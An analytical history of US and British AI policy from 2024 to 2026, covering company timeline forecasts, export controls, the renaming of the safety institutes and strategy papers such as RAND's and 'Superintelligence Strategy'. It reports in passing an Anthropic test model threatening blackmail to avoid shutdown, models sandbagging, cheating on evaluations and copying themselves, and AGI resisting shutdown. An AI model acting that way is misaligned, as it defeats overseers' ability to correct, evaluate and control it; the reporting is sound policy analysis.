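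Amodei, too, had told the Senate in 2023 that a lead would allow more time for safety. By January 2025 the administration had a detailed rule for keeping the lead, but safety testing in the United States was still voluntary, and American labs were not required to use the extra time for safety.

Buchanan also worried about theft from the labs. He said researchers at "the right San Francisco house party" talked about valuable techniques, though they did not share the models themselves. The memorandum had offered the companies help with security, but he noted his team had little time to build on it.

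Buchanan's weakest answers were about jobs. Klein asked what the White House had planned for workers if AI was about to transform their jobs. Buchanan said several times that he was not a labor economist. He said officials had consulted economists, but any serious response would need Congress, which made it "more of an intellectual exercise than it was a policy exercise". He doubted that retraining would be enough and had reservations about a universal basic income, but offered no alternative. The memorandum's two studies of the economy instead examined the supply of AI talent and what gave American AI companies their advantage.

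Klein complained that people who predicted the most transformative technology in history became vague when he asked what to do about it. Buchanan answered that someone can see a trend clearly without having a "14-point plan" for 2027, and that officials should understand a policy before adopting it. That is a fair defense of caution about regulation but a weaker one for holding off on contingency planning, because governments often plan for pandemics and wars without knowing when they will happen.

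### What the government knew

Klein stressed that Buchanan did not work for an AI company. Buchanan therefore had less self-interest than a lab executive, but this did not give him independent evidence. The growth in computing power and the improvement in models were mostly public knowledge, and much of the data came from the labs. Buchanan cited no secret finding about when AGI would arrive. The classified annex or other intelligence might contain one, but nothing he or Sullivan said in public depends on it.

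The government had some evidence of its own. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest to test AI's ability to find and fix software flaws. In late 2024, the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Officials had also followed the Chinese company DeepSeek since its first coding model in November 2023. This evidence helped officials judge what AI could already do, but to predict when AGI would arrive, they had to extrapolate, as people in San Francisco did.

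Buchanan said the government was at a disadvantage. The Pentagon had understood earlier breakthroughs, such as nuclear weapons and the early internet, from the start because it had funded them. It had not funded the recent advances in AI, so it did not have that understanding "by default". Sullivan had also heard from experts who expected AI progress to plateau, which makes it hard to say the government knew powerful AI was coming.

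The public record shows at most that Biden's top AI adviser, and probably some colleagues, believed very powerful AI was near. An early commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, argued that the officials' weak response showed they did not know AGI was coming. The commenter, who was skeptical of the labs' forecasts, thought anyone who truly accepted them would want to nationalize or ban the technology. But people often fail to act on dangers they believe in, and officials with a few months left in office could do little that their successors could not undo.

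METR's 2026 measurements make Buchanan's hedged forecast look much better than it did to many listeners in March 2025, but he could have made it without access to classified information.

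## 2024–2025: What AI company chiefs told the government

Buchanan recalled the labs telling him that powerful AI was coming sooner than he thought. Those conversations were private, but from July 2024 to June 2025 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also made their case in public, and their companies and Google sent the Trump White House written advice. Readers can therefore compare what each company predicted with what it wanted.

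Altman published an op-ed in the Washington Post on July 25, 2024. In October, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on the good that AI could do. In January 2025 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Later that month, after DeepSeek's R1 model caused Nvidia's share price to fall about 17%, Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. In June 2025 he argued in the New York Times against a ban on state AI laws.

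AI companies made their formal submissions in March 2025. In February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the public for advice on an AI Action Plan. The plan's stated purpose was to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to NITRD, the federal computing program that published the replies. Companies that wanted to be heard had good reason to write about dominance too. Anthropic (2025) replied on March 6. A week later, Lehane (2025), a vice president of OpenAI, sent the company's proposals, and Google filed its *Response* (2025).

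| Text | Date predicted | What would arrive | Threat named | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Washington Post, July 2024 | None | Not defined | Authoritarian governments using AI to spy, hack and keep power | Lab security, data centers and power plants, clear export rules, global norms |
| Amodei, October 2024 | "As early as 2026", perhaps much later | Smarter than a Nobel winner in most fields, in millions of fast copies | AI-powered authoritarianism | A coalition of democracies that stays ahead and limits rivals' chips |
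| Amodei and Pottinger, January 2025 | Probably by 2027 | Smarter than Nobel winners in most sciences | China catching up | Stronger chip controls |
| Amodei on DeepSeek, January 2025 | "Most likely" 2026–2027 | Smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Chinese military dominance | Well-enforced chip controls, a ban on the H20 chip |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "As soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Equal to Nobel winners or better in most disciplines, able to work alone for weeks | Biological and cyber misuse, theft of models, China | Government testing, tighter chip controls, lab security, 50 gigawatts of power |
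| Lehane for OpenAI, March 2025 | None for AGI | AGI, not defined | China overtaking America by 2030 | Relief from state laws, copyright protection for AI training, infrastructure, wider exports |
| Google, March 2025 | None | AGI, mentioned once and not defined | Losing the lead through bad policy | Energy, looser export rules, copyright exceptions, relief from state laws |
| Amodei, New York Times, June 2025 | Fundamental change possible within two years | Not defined | Models that deceive or help with attacks | No ban on state laws, a federal transparency rule |

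### From "could" to "will"

Anthropic's forecast became firmer between October 2024 and March 2025. In October, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer, and then set the question aside. By January he thought 2026 or 2027 most likely. In the March submission, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

In its web summary of that submission, Anthropic wrote instead that it expected them to arrive "in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this to Amodei's October essay, though he had said nothing so definite there. The company itself, rather than an official who misread it, had changed an earliest plausible date to an expected one and dropped most of 2027 from the range. The newsletter Transformer quoted the firmer version in *What AI companies want from Trump*.

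Anthropic also made a safer prediction in the submission, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". That gives it until January 2029.

Anthropic's submission used a weaker definition than Amodei's essay. The essay describes an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The submission describes only AI "matching or exceeding" Nobel winners and leaves out the copies and their speed. It keeps the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", although "country" seems to refer to the copies.

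OpenAI gave the government no date for AGI. Lehane wrote that American companies were approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Altman had used the same year in his op-ed. That year is China's target for leading the world in AI, but someone reading Lehane's sentence quickly could easily mistake it for a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

Altman was less guarded elsewhere. In September 2024 he wrote on his personal site that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", as Morris (2024) reported in Fortune. Two to three thousand days from then would fall between March 2030 and December 2032. Lehane linked to this essay in OpenAI's submission for its promise of prosperity, but left out the forecast. In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly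 complex problems at human level in many fields, which is a much lower bar than Amodei sets for powerful AI.

In place of a date, Lehane offered trends. One was that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it:

intelligence ≈ log(resources)

Under this rule, going from $1 billion to $10 billion buys the same improvement as going from $100 million to $1 billion, which seems like a reason to stop spending at some point. Lehane avoided this conclusion by adding that the social and economic value of each equal step rises "super-exponentially". He gave no evidence for that claim, the one an investor or a finance ministry would most want to check.

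Google mentioned "progress toward Artificial General Intelligence" once in twelve pages, as a reason for the government to help develop safeguards for the most capable systems. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the same month that AGI was probably five to ten years away.

OpenAI and Google toned down their language for the general public, while Anthropic strengthened its language. In OpenAI's submission, Lehane defined "freedom of intelligence" as the freedom to benefit from AGI. In its web announcement, OpenAI (2025) changed this to benefiting from "AI as it advances". Google's submission mentioned AGI once, and Google left that mention out of its summary.

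### What each company wanted

The chip controls are where the predicted date mattered most. DeepSeek had apparently matched American models cheaply, which many people took as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year anyway. He judged DeepSeek's V3 model to be worse than the American models of a year earlier by about a factor of two, so an eightfold saving was normal:

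4 × 2 = 8

He also argued that when training gets cheaper, companies train better models instead of spending less, so the number of chips still matters. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, worth about $1 billion. He thought a country could hide purchases on that scale, but not the tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips needed to build AI smarter than nearly everyone. If the controls held, he argued, only America and its allies would have such AI in 2026 or 2027. They might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can help build smarter AI systems.

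The last step depends on both short timelines and automated AI research. If powerful AI were twenty years away, China would have time to build its own chip industry, and a ban might only encourage it to hurry. Amodei himself said it was unclear whether the lead would last.

Anthropic used this argument to ask the government to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The H20 is weaker than the H100 for initial training but very good at generating text, and newer training methods require huge amounts of generated text. Biden's January 2025 rule exempted orders worth up to about $40 million from licensing, and Anthropic also asked for that limit to be lowered.

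Lehane proposed keeping Biden's three tiers of countries but moving many more countries into the top tier and abolishing the national caps. He described the aim in sales terms, as capturing the "serviceable addressable market" for democratic AI. Google, one of the largest American cloud providers, complained that the rule burdened those providers disproportionately. Anthropic did not sell chips or rent out data centers, so it could support strict controls at less cost to itself.

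All three companies wanted more electricity. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It proposed that the United States build 50 gigawatts for AI by then. Someone who expected AI to improve slowly would have little reason to build that fast. Google cited a projection that data center demand for AI would grow by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026.

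OpenAI wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to move orders of gas turbines and transformers for data centers to the front of manufacturers' queues. Biden had used the same law in 2023 for a reporting rule aimed at AI companies, including OpenAI.

OpenAI and Google asked the government to protect their ability to train on other people's copyrighted work. Lehane argued that Chinese developers would use the data regardless, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Anthropic did not mention copyright in its submission, although authors were suing it too.

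OpenAI and Google also wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models. Lehane counted 781 AI-related state bills. He proposed that companies voluntarily work with the federal government on testing in exchange for protection from liability and from state rules such as California's SB 1047, a safety bill the governor had vetoed in 2024. Google added that developers should not be responsible for customers' misuse of their models.

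The submissions barely mention loss of control. Anthropic's closest reference was a proposal to study what security might be needed to keep "sufficient control" over highly agentic models, which act largely on their own. Three months later, Amodei opened his New York Times op-ed with a test in which an Anthropic model threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had published that test only in May, so timing explains some of the difference. But the company had worried about such behavior since its founding, and it led its submission with China after the administration had asked about dominance.

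Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that safety advocates had pushed for transparency, chip controls and better data because these "felt like all that was possible". Washington's shift from warnings about AI to talk of beating China therefore began partly with the companies, which chose the arguments they thought officials would accept.

In his 2024 op-ed, Altman wrote that setting global norms would require the United States "to engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) quoted the op-ed at length, and Ma (2024), writing in Fortune, listed its four requests. Both articles left out that line but kept the claim that democracies had to win.

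### The dispute over motives

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks national security has become an excuse for avoiding regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's line about 2030 and Google's about a "global AI competition", and calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the race. It depends on three assumptions, all of which Abiri rejects:

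- A country that deregulates can gain a lead that lasts. Abiri points out that the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- Regulation slows innovation substantially. Abiri thinks clear rules often help companies, by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment.
- Moving faster makes a country safer on balance. Abiri expects more propaganda and hacking in the near term, easier biological weapons later, and eventually AGI that nobody can control.

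The shrinking gap is a problem for Amodei as well as for opponents of regulation, because he also hoped for a durable lead. In January 2025 he attributed DeepSeek's success to a brief "crossover point", when a new training method was still cheap enough for several companies to do well with it. He expected that period to end quickly, yet Chinese companies were still releasing strong reasoning models in 2026. But a short lead is also easier to lose. If being two months ahead matters at the moment when AI takes over AI research, a rule that delays the leader by three months would erase an important advantage. Abiri's case is stronger if no such moment is coming, or if the leader would use those months recklessly.

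Much of the research on whether regulation slows innovation concerns environmental rules, as Abiri acknowledges, so it is only a rough guide to AI. The companies' evidence was no better. The 781 bills OpenAI cited were proposals, most state bills never become law, and many AI bills have nothing to do with frontier models. Lehane also argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, but that is also true of tax and labor laws.

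Copyright is the clearest example of a commercial dispute presented as a security problem. OpenAI told the White House that fair use was a matter of national security while the New York Times and several authors were suing it. The argument has some force if American companies would otherwise lose the data altogether, but they could also pay for it, an option Lehane did not discuss.

The companies' defenders can point out that some of them asked for rules that would cost them money, but OpenAI is a poor example. In 2023 Altman wanted a federal agency to license the most capable models, including OpenAI's. By July 2024 he no longer mentioned one, and GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* noted an "undertone" that the industry should regulate itself. OpenAI's 2025 submission described cooperation with the government as "purely voluntary".

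Anthropic has its own doubters. At the Council on Foreign Relations, the moderator, Michael Froman, told Amodei that a cynic would call the company's talk of its mission "all marketing". In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that the government should require developers to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks. The newsletter Transformer found "nothing particularly stringent" in Anthropic's requests. One of them, a ban on exporting Nvidia's H20 chips to China, would mostly have cost Nvidia money, and it would have hampered Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

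Amodei's opposition to the ban on state laws is harder to explain by self-interest. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which would have spared Anthropic a good deal of regulatory work, but the measure did not become law. Anthropic later supported transparency laws in California and New York that applied to it. The company already published its safety policies, so complying was fairly easy for it and harder for competitors that did not publish theirs.

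In June 2026 Amodei went much further and asked for mandatory outside testing of frontier models, with a government power to block their release. Five months earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had recommended limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger. He said the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview had since provided that evidence. His request supports the view that Anthropic means what it says about risk, because a power to block releases could badly hurt Anthropic's business, though Anthropic could sincerely want the rule and also benefit from it.

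The race argument continued after the March submissions. Anthropic said that many of the recommendations in the July 2025 Action Plan reflected its advice, but it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Federal Register, 2025). OpenAI and Google had argued much the same in March, but Vice President Vance had done so a month before them.

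### How the dates have held up

By December 2026, AI met parts of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. One of his tests was proving unsolved theorems, and AI systems had proved some that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Models could also use a computer much as an office worker does, and they wrote most of the code at the major AI companies. It was less clear that they matched Nobel winners in most disciplines, particularly in laboratory sciences, where greater intelligence does not make cells grow faster.

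Reliability was another gap. Anthropic's standard was a "highly capable employee" who can work alone for days or weeks. In METR's spring tests, Mythos Preview could handle two-day assignments only about half the time. Few employers would call a worker with that record highly capable, though stronger models have followed.

Amodei's own estimates have moved somewhat later. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could arrive in as little as one to two years (Fortune, 2026). In June he thought it likely if the scaling laws held for "a year or two longer", that is, until mid-2027 to mid-2028. The middle of his range was about two years away in January 2025 and a year and a half away in June 2026, so his expected date came only about six months closer in seventeen months. This is only a rough check, because these were loose phrases, not careful forecasts.

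Anthropic's March 2025 forecast appears in two wordings, and the difference now matters a good deal. "As soon as late 2026 or 2027" still looks reasonable, with a year left to run. The web summary's version, "late 2026 or early 2027", has only months left, and by June 2026 Amodei seemed to expect a later date. An official who planned around the summary would have been too early, though probably not by much, given how fast models improved in the second half of 2026.

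Altman's "few thousand days" will not end before 2030. He also wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce, as Time reported. Programmers began to rely on agents in 2025, but a material change in output is hard to find outside software. The models of late 2026 probably meet the loose definition of AGI he gave in February 2025, and those of 2025 arguably did too.

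## 2025: US and British agencies replace "safety" with "security" and "standards"

The Trump administration had already dropped AI safety as a stated goal when AI companies sent the White House their advice in March 2025. By June, the American and British governments had both removed "safety" from the names of the bodies that tested AI models for them. The British body stopped working on bias but kept nearly everything else, including research on loss of control. The American body kept testing whether models could help with hacking and weapons, but its new list of duties left out loss of control and added several about foreign competition.

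### A new president and a speech in Paris

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. According to a note in the U.S. Code, he did this through Executive Order 14148, where Biden's order was one item in a long list. The revocation ended the duty to report large training runs and safety tests.

Three days later, Trump signed a second order, setting out the policy that would replace Biden's. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) aims to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or cancel whatever got in the way of that goal. He also wanted AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order does not contain the word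 "safety". It did not close the AI Safety Institute, but it left the staff with little idea of what their job now was.

In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The phrase is strong, given that the main requirement Biden's order placed on AI developers was for the few largest to submit reports.

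Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy abroad on February 11 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, part of a series that Britain had started in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Vance said, as quoted in R Street Institute's admiring commentary, *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. Platformer's critical commentary, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, quotes his best-known line, that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors, a suspicion that senators of both parties had heard at the 2023 hearings.

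Vance warned about hostile states using AI, but he did not want worries about the technology itself to slow American companies down. His first point, according to the extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025), was that American AI would remain "the gold standard worldwide". In a passage transcribed in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said that authoritarian governments had used AI to spy on people, censor speech and strengthen their militaries, and he promised to block such efforts "full stop".

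The United States did not sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI, and neither did Britain, Fortune (2025) reported.

### Britain: a new name for mostly the same work

On February 14, three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The timing suggests that he wanted to please Washington, but no public document shows it, and the institute had worked closely with the intelligence agencies from the beginning. The same day, Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

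In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release on the change, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". But according to the same release, the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech" and would gain a team to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and images of child sexual abuse.

The institute's founding document, UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four priorities for testing:

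- abilities that could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons
- effects on society, including manipulation, loss of privacy, biased answers and systemic discrimination
- how well a model's safeguards stand up to attack
- loss of control, including whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or help build more powerful systems

Kyle later told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). This was not quite true, as the second item on that list shows, but the institute had been moving away from work on bias for some time. *Our First Year*, a November 2024 review by Ilott and Leung, two of the institute's leaders, still included effects on society among the things it tested but did not mention bias or discrimination.

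The fourth priority survived. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, has a section on autonomous systems that covers whether models might try to escape human control permanently. For that work, the institute's researchers built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. They also study how well AI can do AI research, the step that many short-timeline forecasts depend on.

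*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the institute tested 16 models in its first year and had tested a total of more than 30 by December 2025. The newer tests included ways to detect "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities from testers. Research on society also continued, including a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants.

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government set aside £240 million for the renamed institute in June 2025. The AI Security Institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In July 2026, the prime minister moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the center of government (UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*).

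The institute gained no power over companies. In 2024, Ilott and Leung had looked forward to a law that would give it more independence. In an exchange transcribed by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualized images, and asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach.

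### The United States: from AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The American institute fared much worse that spring. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Nobody invited the institute's staff to Paris, and the following week Axios (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the institute in mass firings of probationary employees, who made up most of its staff because it was new. Fortune noted that Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier.

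In March, NIST changed its instructions to outside scientists working with the institute. Smith (2025) writes in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that the agency removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It told them instead to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", which echoes Trump's January order.

On June 3, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute never had the power to regulate, so the complaint does not fit it well.

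National security had been a large part of the institute's work before Trump returned, and many of the duties in Lutnick's announcement were old ones. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had made the institute the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing, and CAISI kept that role. It would still test whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A task force of experts from the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, predated the name change and kept growing after it.

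Lutnick gave the institute tasks that Biden's memorandum had not. CAISI was to compare American AI with that of "adversary" countries, track how widely people used foreign systems, and assess the state of international competition. Abroad, it was to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and secure American dominance of technical standards.

| What the testing body covers | Britain, 2023 | Britain, 2025 | US, 2024 | US, June 2025 |
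|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with hacking and with biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | One of four testing priorities | Yes, under "autonomous systems" | Tests for malicious behavior by models acting alone | Not listed |
| Discrimination | Among the effects on society | Left to other government programs | "AI fairness" among partners' expected skills | Not listed |
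| Power to block a release | None | None | None | None |

Lutnick's announcement said CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks". This wording matters for people who expect AI to advance quickly, because a danger that researchers expect in two years is hard to demonstrate now. Amodei's 2023 forecast about biological weapons, for example, would not have met that standard until about 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule the danger out. A testing body that waits for proof will usually find a problem at about the same time as the company that built the model.

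Lutnick told CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI. Safety researchers fear something close to this from any very capable system. The 2024 memorandum had called for testing frontier models for malicious behavior regardless of which country they came from, and the first two models to be tested were almost certain to be American.

### What the center did next

In practice, CAISI evaluated American models as well as foreign ones. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards so that its staff could see what the models could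 do without them. Pre-release testing had therefore more or less continued at the center by the time the White House took it up again in 2026.

Most of the center's published assessments of named models since the renaming are of Chinese ones, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, according to NIST's list of its publications. The center also plans to work on bias again, in a new form. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, includes "measuring foreign political bias in models" in the planned work. The same page advertises jobs testing whether attackers can hijack AI agents, which is a danger whoever made the agent.

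CAISI remained small. Congress gave it $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, according to a letter from a group of U.S. House members (2026). IFP, a think tank that favors faster technological progress, estimated that a loan from another federal fund brought the total to about $15 million. It thought the center needed at least $26 million to do a limited version of its job. The British institute has several times as much money, although Britain's economy is much smaller and its only leading lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

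In May 2026, NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organizations that works on AI measurement, became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The National (2026) linked the change to new goals of innovation and adoption. CAISI was also renamed after Trump's "Super Intelligence" order that September, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats CAISI's June 2025 duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

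### Why safety advocates had changed their own vocabulary

By 2025, many people who worried about advanced AI had been talking about security for years. Matheny did so before the Senate in 2023. The term was accurate, since theft, hacking and biological attacks are security problems. It also helped with senators who had little patience for talk of extinction but were already worried about China.

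"Safety" had meanwhile acquired several meanings. At the frontier labs, it often meant keeping control of systems more capable than people. In Britain's 2023 document, it also covered discrimination and privacy. Many Republicans associated it with technology companies policing political speech, which is probably why Lutnick brought up censorship. Kyle seems to have had a similar complaint in mind when he said the British institute would stay out of free speech. A researcher who studied self-copying AI could avoid the argument about speech by calling the subject "security".

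Competitiveness served as an argument for funding. In April 2026, House members asked the appropriators to fund testing and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as ways to maintain "the United States' edge". IFP argued that a well-funded CAISI would help American companies succeed and make American standards the global default. NIST made a similar argument for its own budget, which planned to raise the center's funding to $28 million in the name of "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" (NIST 2026).

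### Was it a good bargain?

Defenders of the change can point out that CAISI still exists, though in February 2025 its staff expected to lose their jobs. Lutnick kept the center in June, and on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants AI safeguards, MacKenzie welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained an "atmosphere of fear". Yet in January 2026 he told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

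The new vocabulary probably made it easier for officials like Kratsios to support the center, but may not be what saved it. MacKenzie also credited lawmakers and industry groups. Companies had reason to want a single federal office that could test for dangers involving classified information. The office is also inexpensive, at $10 million, and it cannot block anything.

Critics thought the agencies' purpose had changed along with their names. Carvao (2025) saw the American renaming as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the British institute's partnership with the defense ministry, warning that frontier models have security flaws and that putting them into military systems could therefore make a country less safe.

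The critics are more convincing about Washington than about London. Britain kept studying models that might deceive their operators or escape their control after it adopted the word "security", so the United States could have adopted the word without leaving those dangers off its list. American officials defined security more narrowly, as protection from foreign governments and from people who misuse AI. Under that definition, an American model that deceives its American developer is hardly a security problem. CAISI's researchers have still worked on part of this, for instance by studying how models cheat on the tests used to evaluate them.

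Amodei had wanted a lead over China partly to gain time for safety. But Vance spoke in Paris of a future to be "won", and in that kind of contest a company loses time when it delays a model to test it further. Advocates who had defended safety research as a way to stay ahead had a weak reply, because their argument did not justify official support for a test that might slow an American lab.

Security work also tends to be secret. In June 2026, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. However, NIST's list includes an assessment of a Chinese model released that August. Secrecy about American models would matter more, because CAISI cannot block a release and publishing its findings is one of its few ways to put pressure on a company.

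## 2025: "AI 2027" and other strategy papers reach Vance and Congress

In Paris in February 2025, Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. In May he told a newspaper columnist that he had read "AI 2027", a scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction. "AI 2027" was the best known of three documents that researchers published that spring, partly for readers in Washington. All three treat very capable AI as a matter of national security and warn that a race with China could end badly.

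### RAND's five problems

RAND, which Matheny still ran, published the first of them in February. On March 25 one of its two authors, Jim Mitre, presented it to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee chaired by Mike Rounds, who had argued against a pause in 2023. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a lab announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. He then listed five problems:

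- AGI could suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back.
- It could change the balance of power more slowly, as some militaries adopt it better than others.
- It could teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
- It could act on its own, against its makers' intentions, and resist being turned off.
- The race to build it could start a war, because countries may act on what they think a rival is about to achieve.

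Mitre called the pace of progress "uncertain and hotly debated" and did not predict a date, but he argued that AGI was plausible enough, and its consequences large enough, to plan for. A senator who thought AGI had a one-in-ten chance of arriving soon could accept that argument. His list of problems also does not make a case for being first to build AGI. On the second problem, he pointed out that in military history, adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it.

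The Washington Times (2025) began its story with the wonder weapons. In a video for RAND, Mitre presented loss of control and a Chinese lead as two contingencies that needed plans. At a June 10 briefing, which NSI summarized in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a country that hurries to avoid being surprised by a wonder weapon gives its rivals more reason to panic and has less time to test its own systems.

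### Deterrence by sabotage

The second document, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), came out in March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023. Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which supplied training data to the labs. They argue that the United States and China will each try to stop the other from building superintelligence alone, and that this could keep both safe.

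Their argument starts with automated AI research. Suppose a lab builds an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and runs 10,000 copies of it:

10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 researchers' worth of work

Even if all this labor sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues call this process an "intelligence recursion". They think people who started one at full speed, with the safeguards of 2025, would probably lose control of it.

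A rival government would therefore face two possible outcomes. If the leading country lost control, everyone would be in danger. If it kept control, it might gain weapons that made the rival's nuclear deterrent useless. Since both outcomes threaten the rival's survival, it has reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They describe a ladder of increasingly drastic steps:

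1. Spying on the lab's messages, devices and buildings
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the finished model disappoints
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants
4. Missile or bomb attacks on the same targets
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI

"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects three other strategies. It argues that letting companies do as they please would put dangerous systems in the hands of terrorists. A voluntary moratorium would fail because nobody could verify it and because militaries want the abilities that would trigger the pause. The third strategy is the Manhattan Project for AI that the congressional commission had recommended four months earlier. The paper argues that China could watch the site by satellite and would act before the project succeeded. Burying the data centers to protect them would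 take years and could raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

Schmidt's earlier commission had wanted America to stay ahead in AI. In 2025 he still wanted strict chip controls and more American chip factories, but he thought trying for total dominance would be dangerous. He and his co-authors quoted Danzig's line that superiority "is not synonymous with security", which Open Philanthropy had also used in 2019 to explain its grant to Georgetown.

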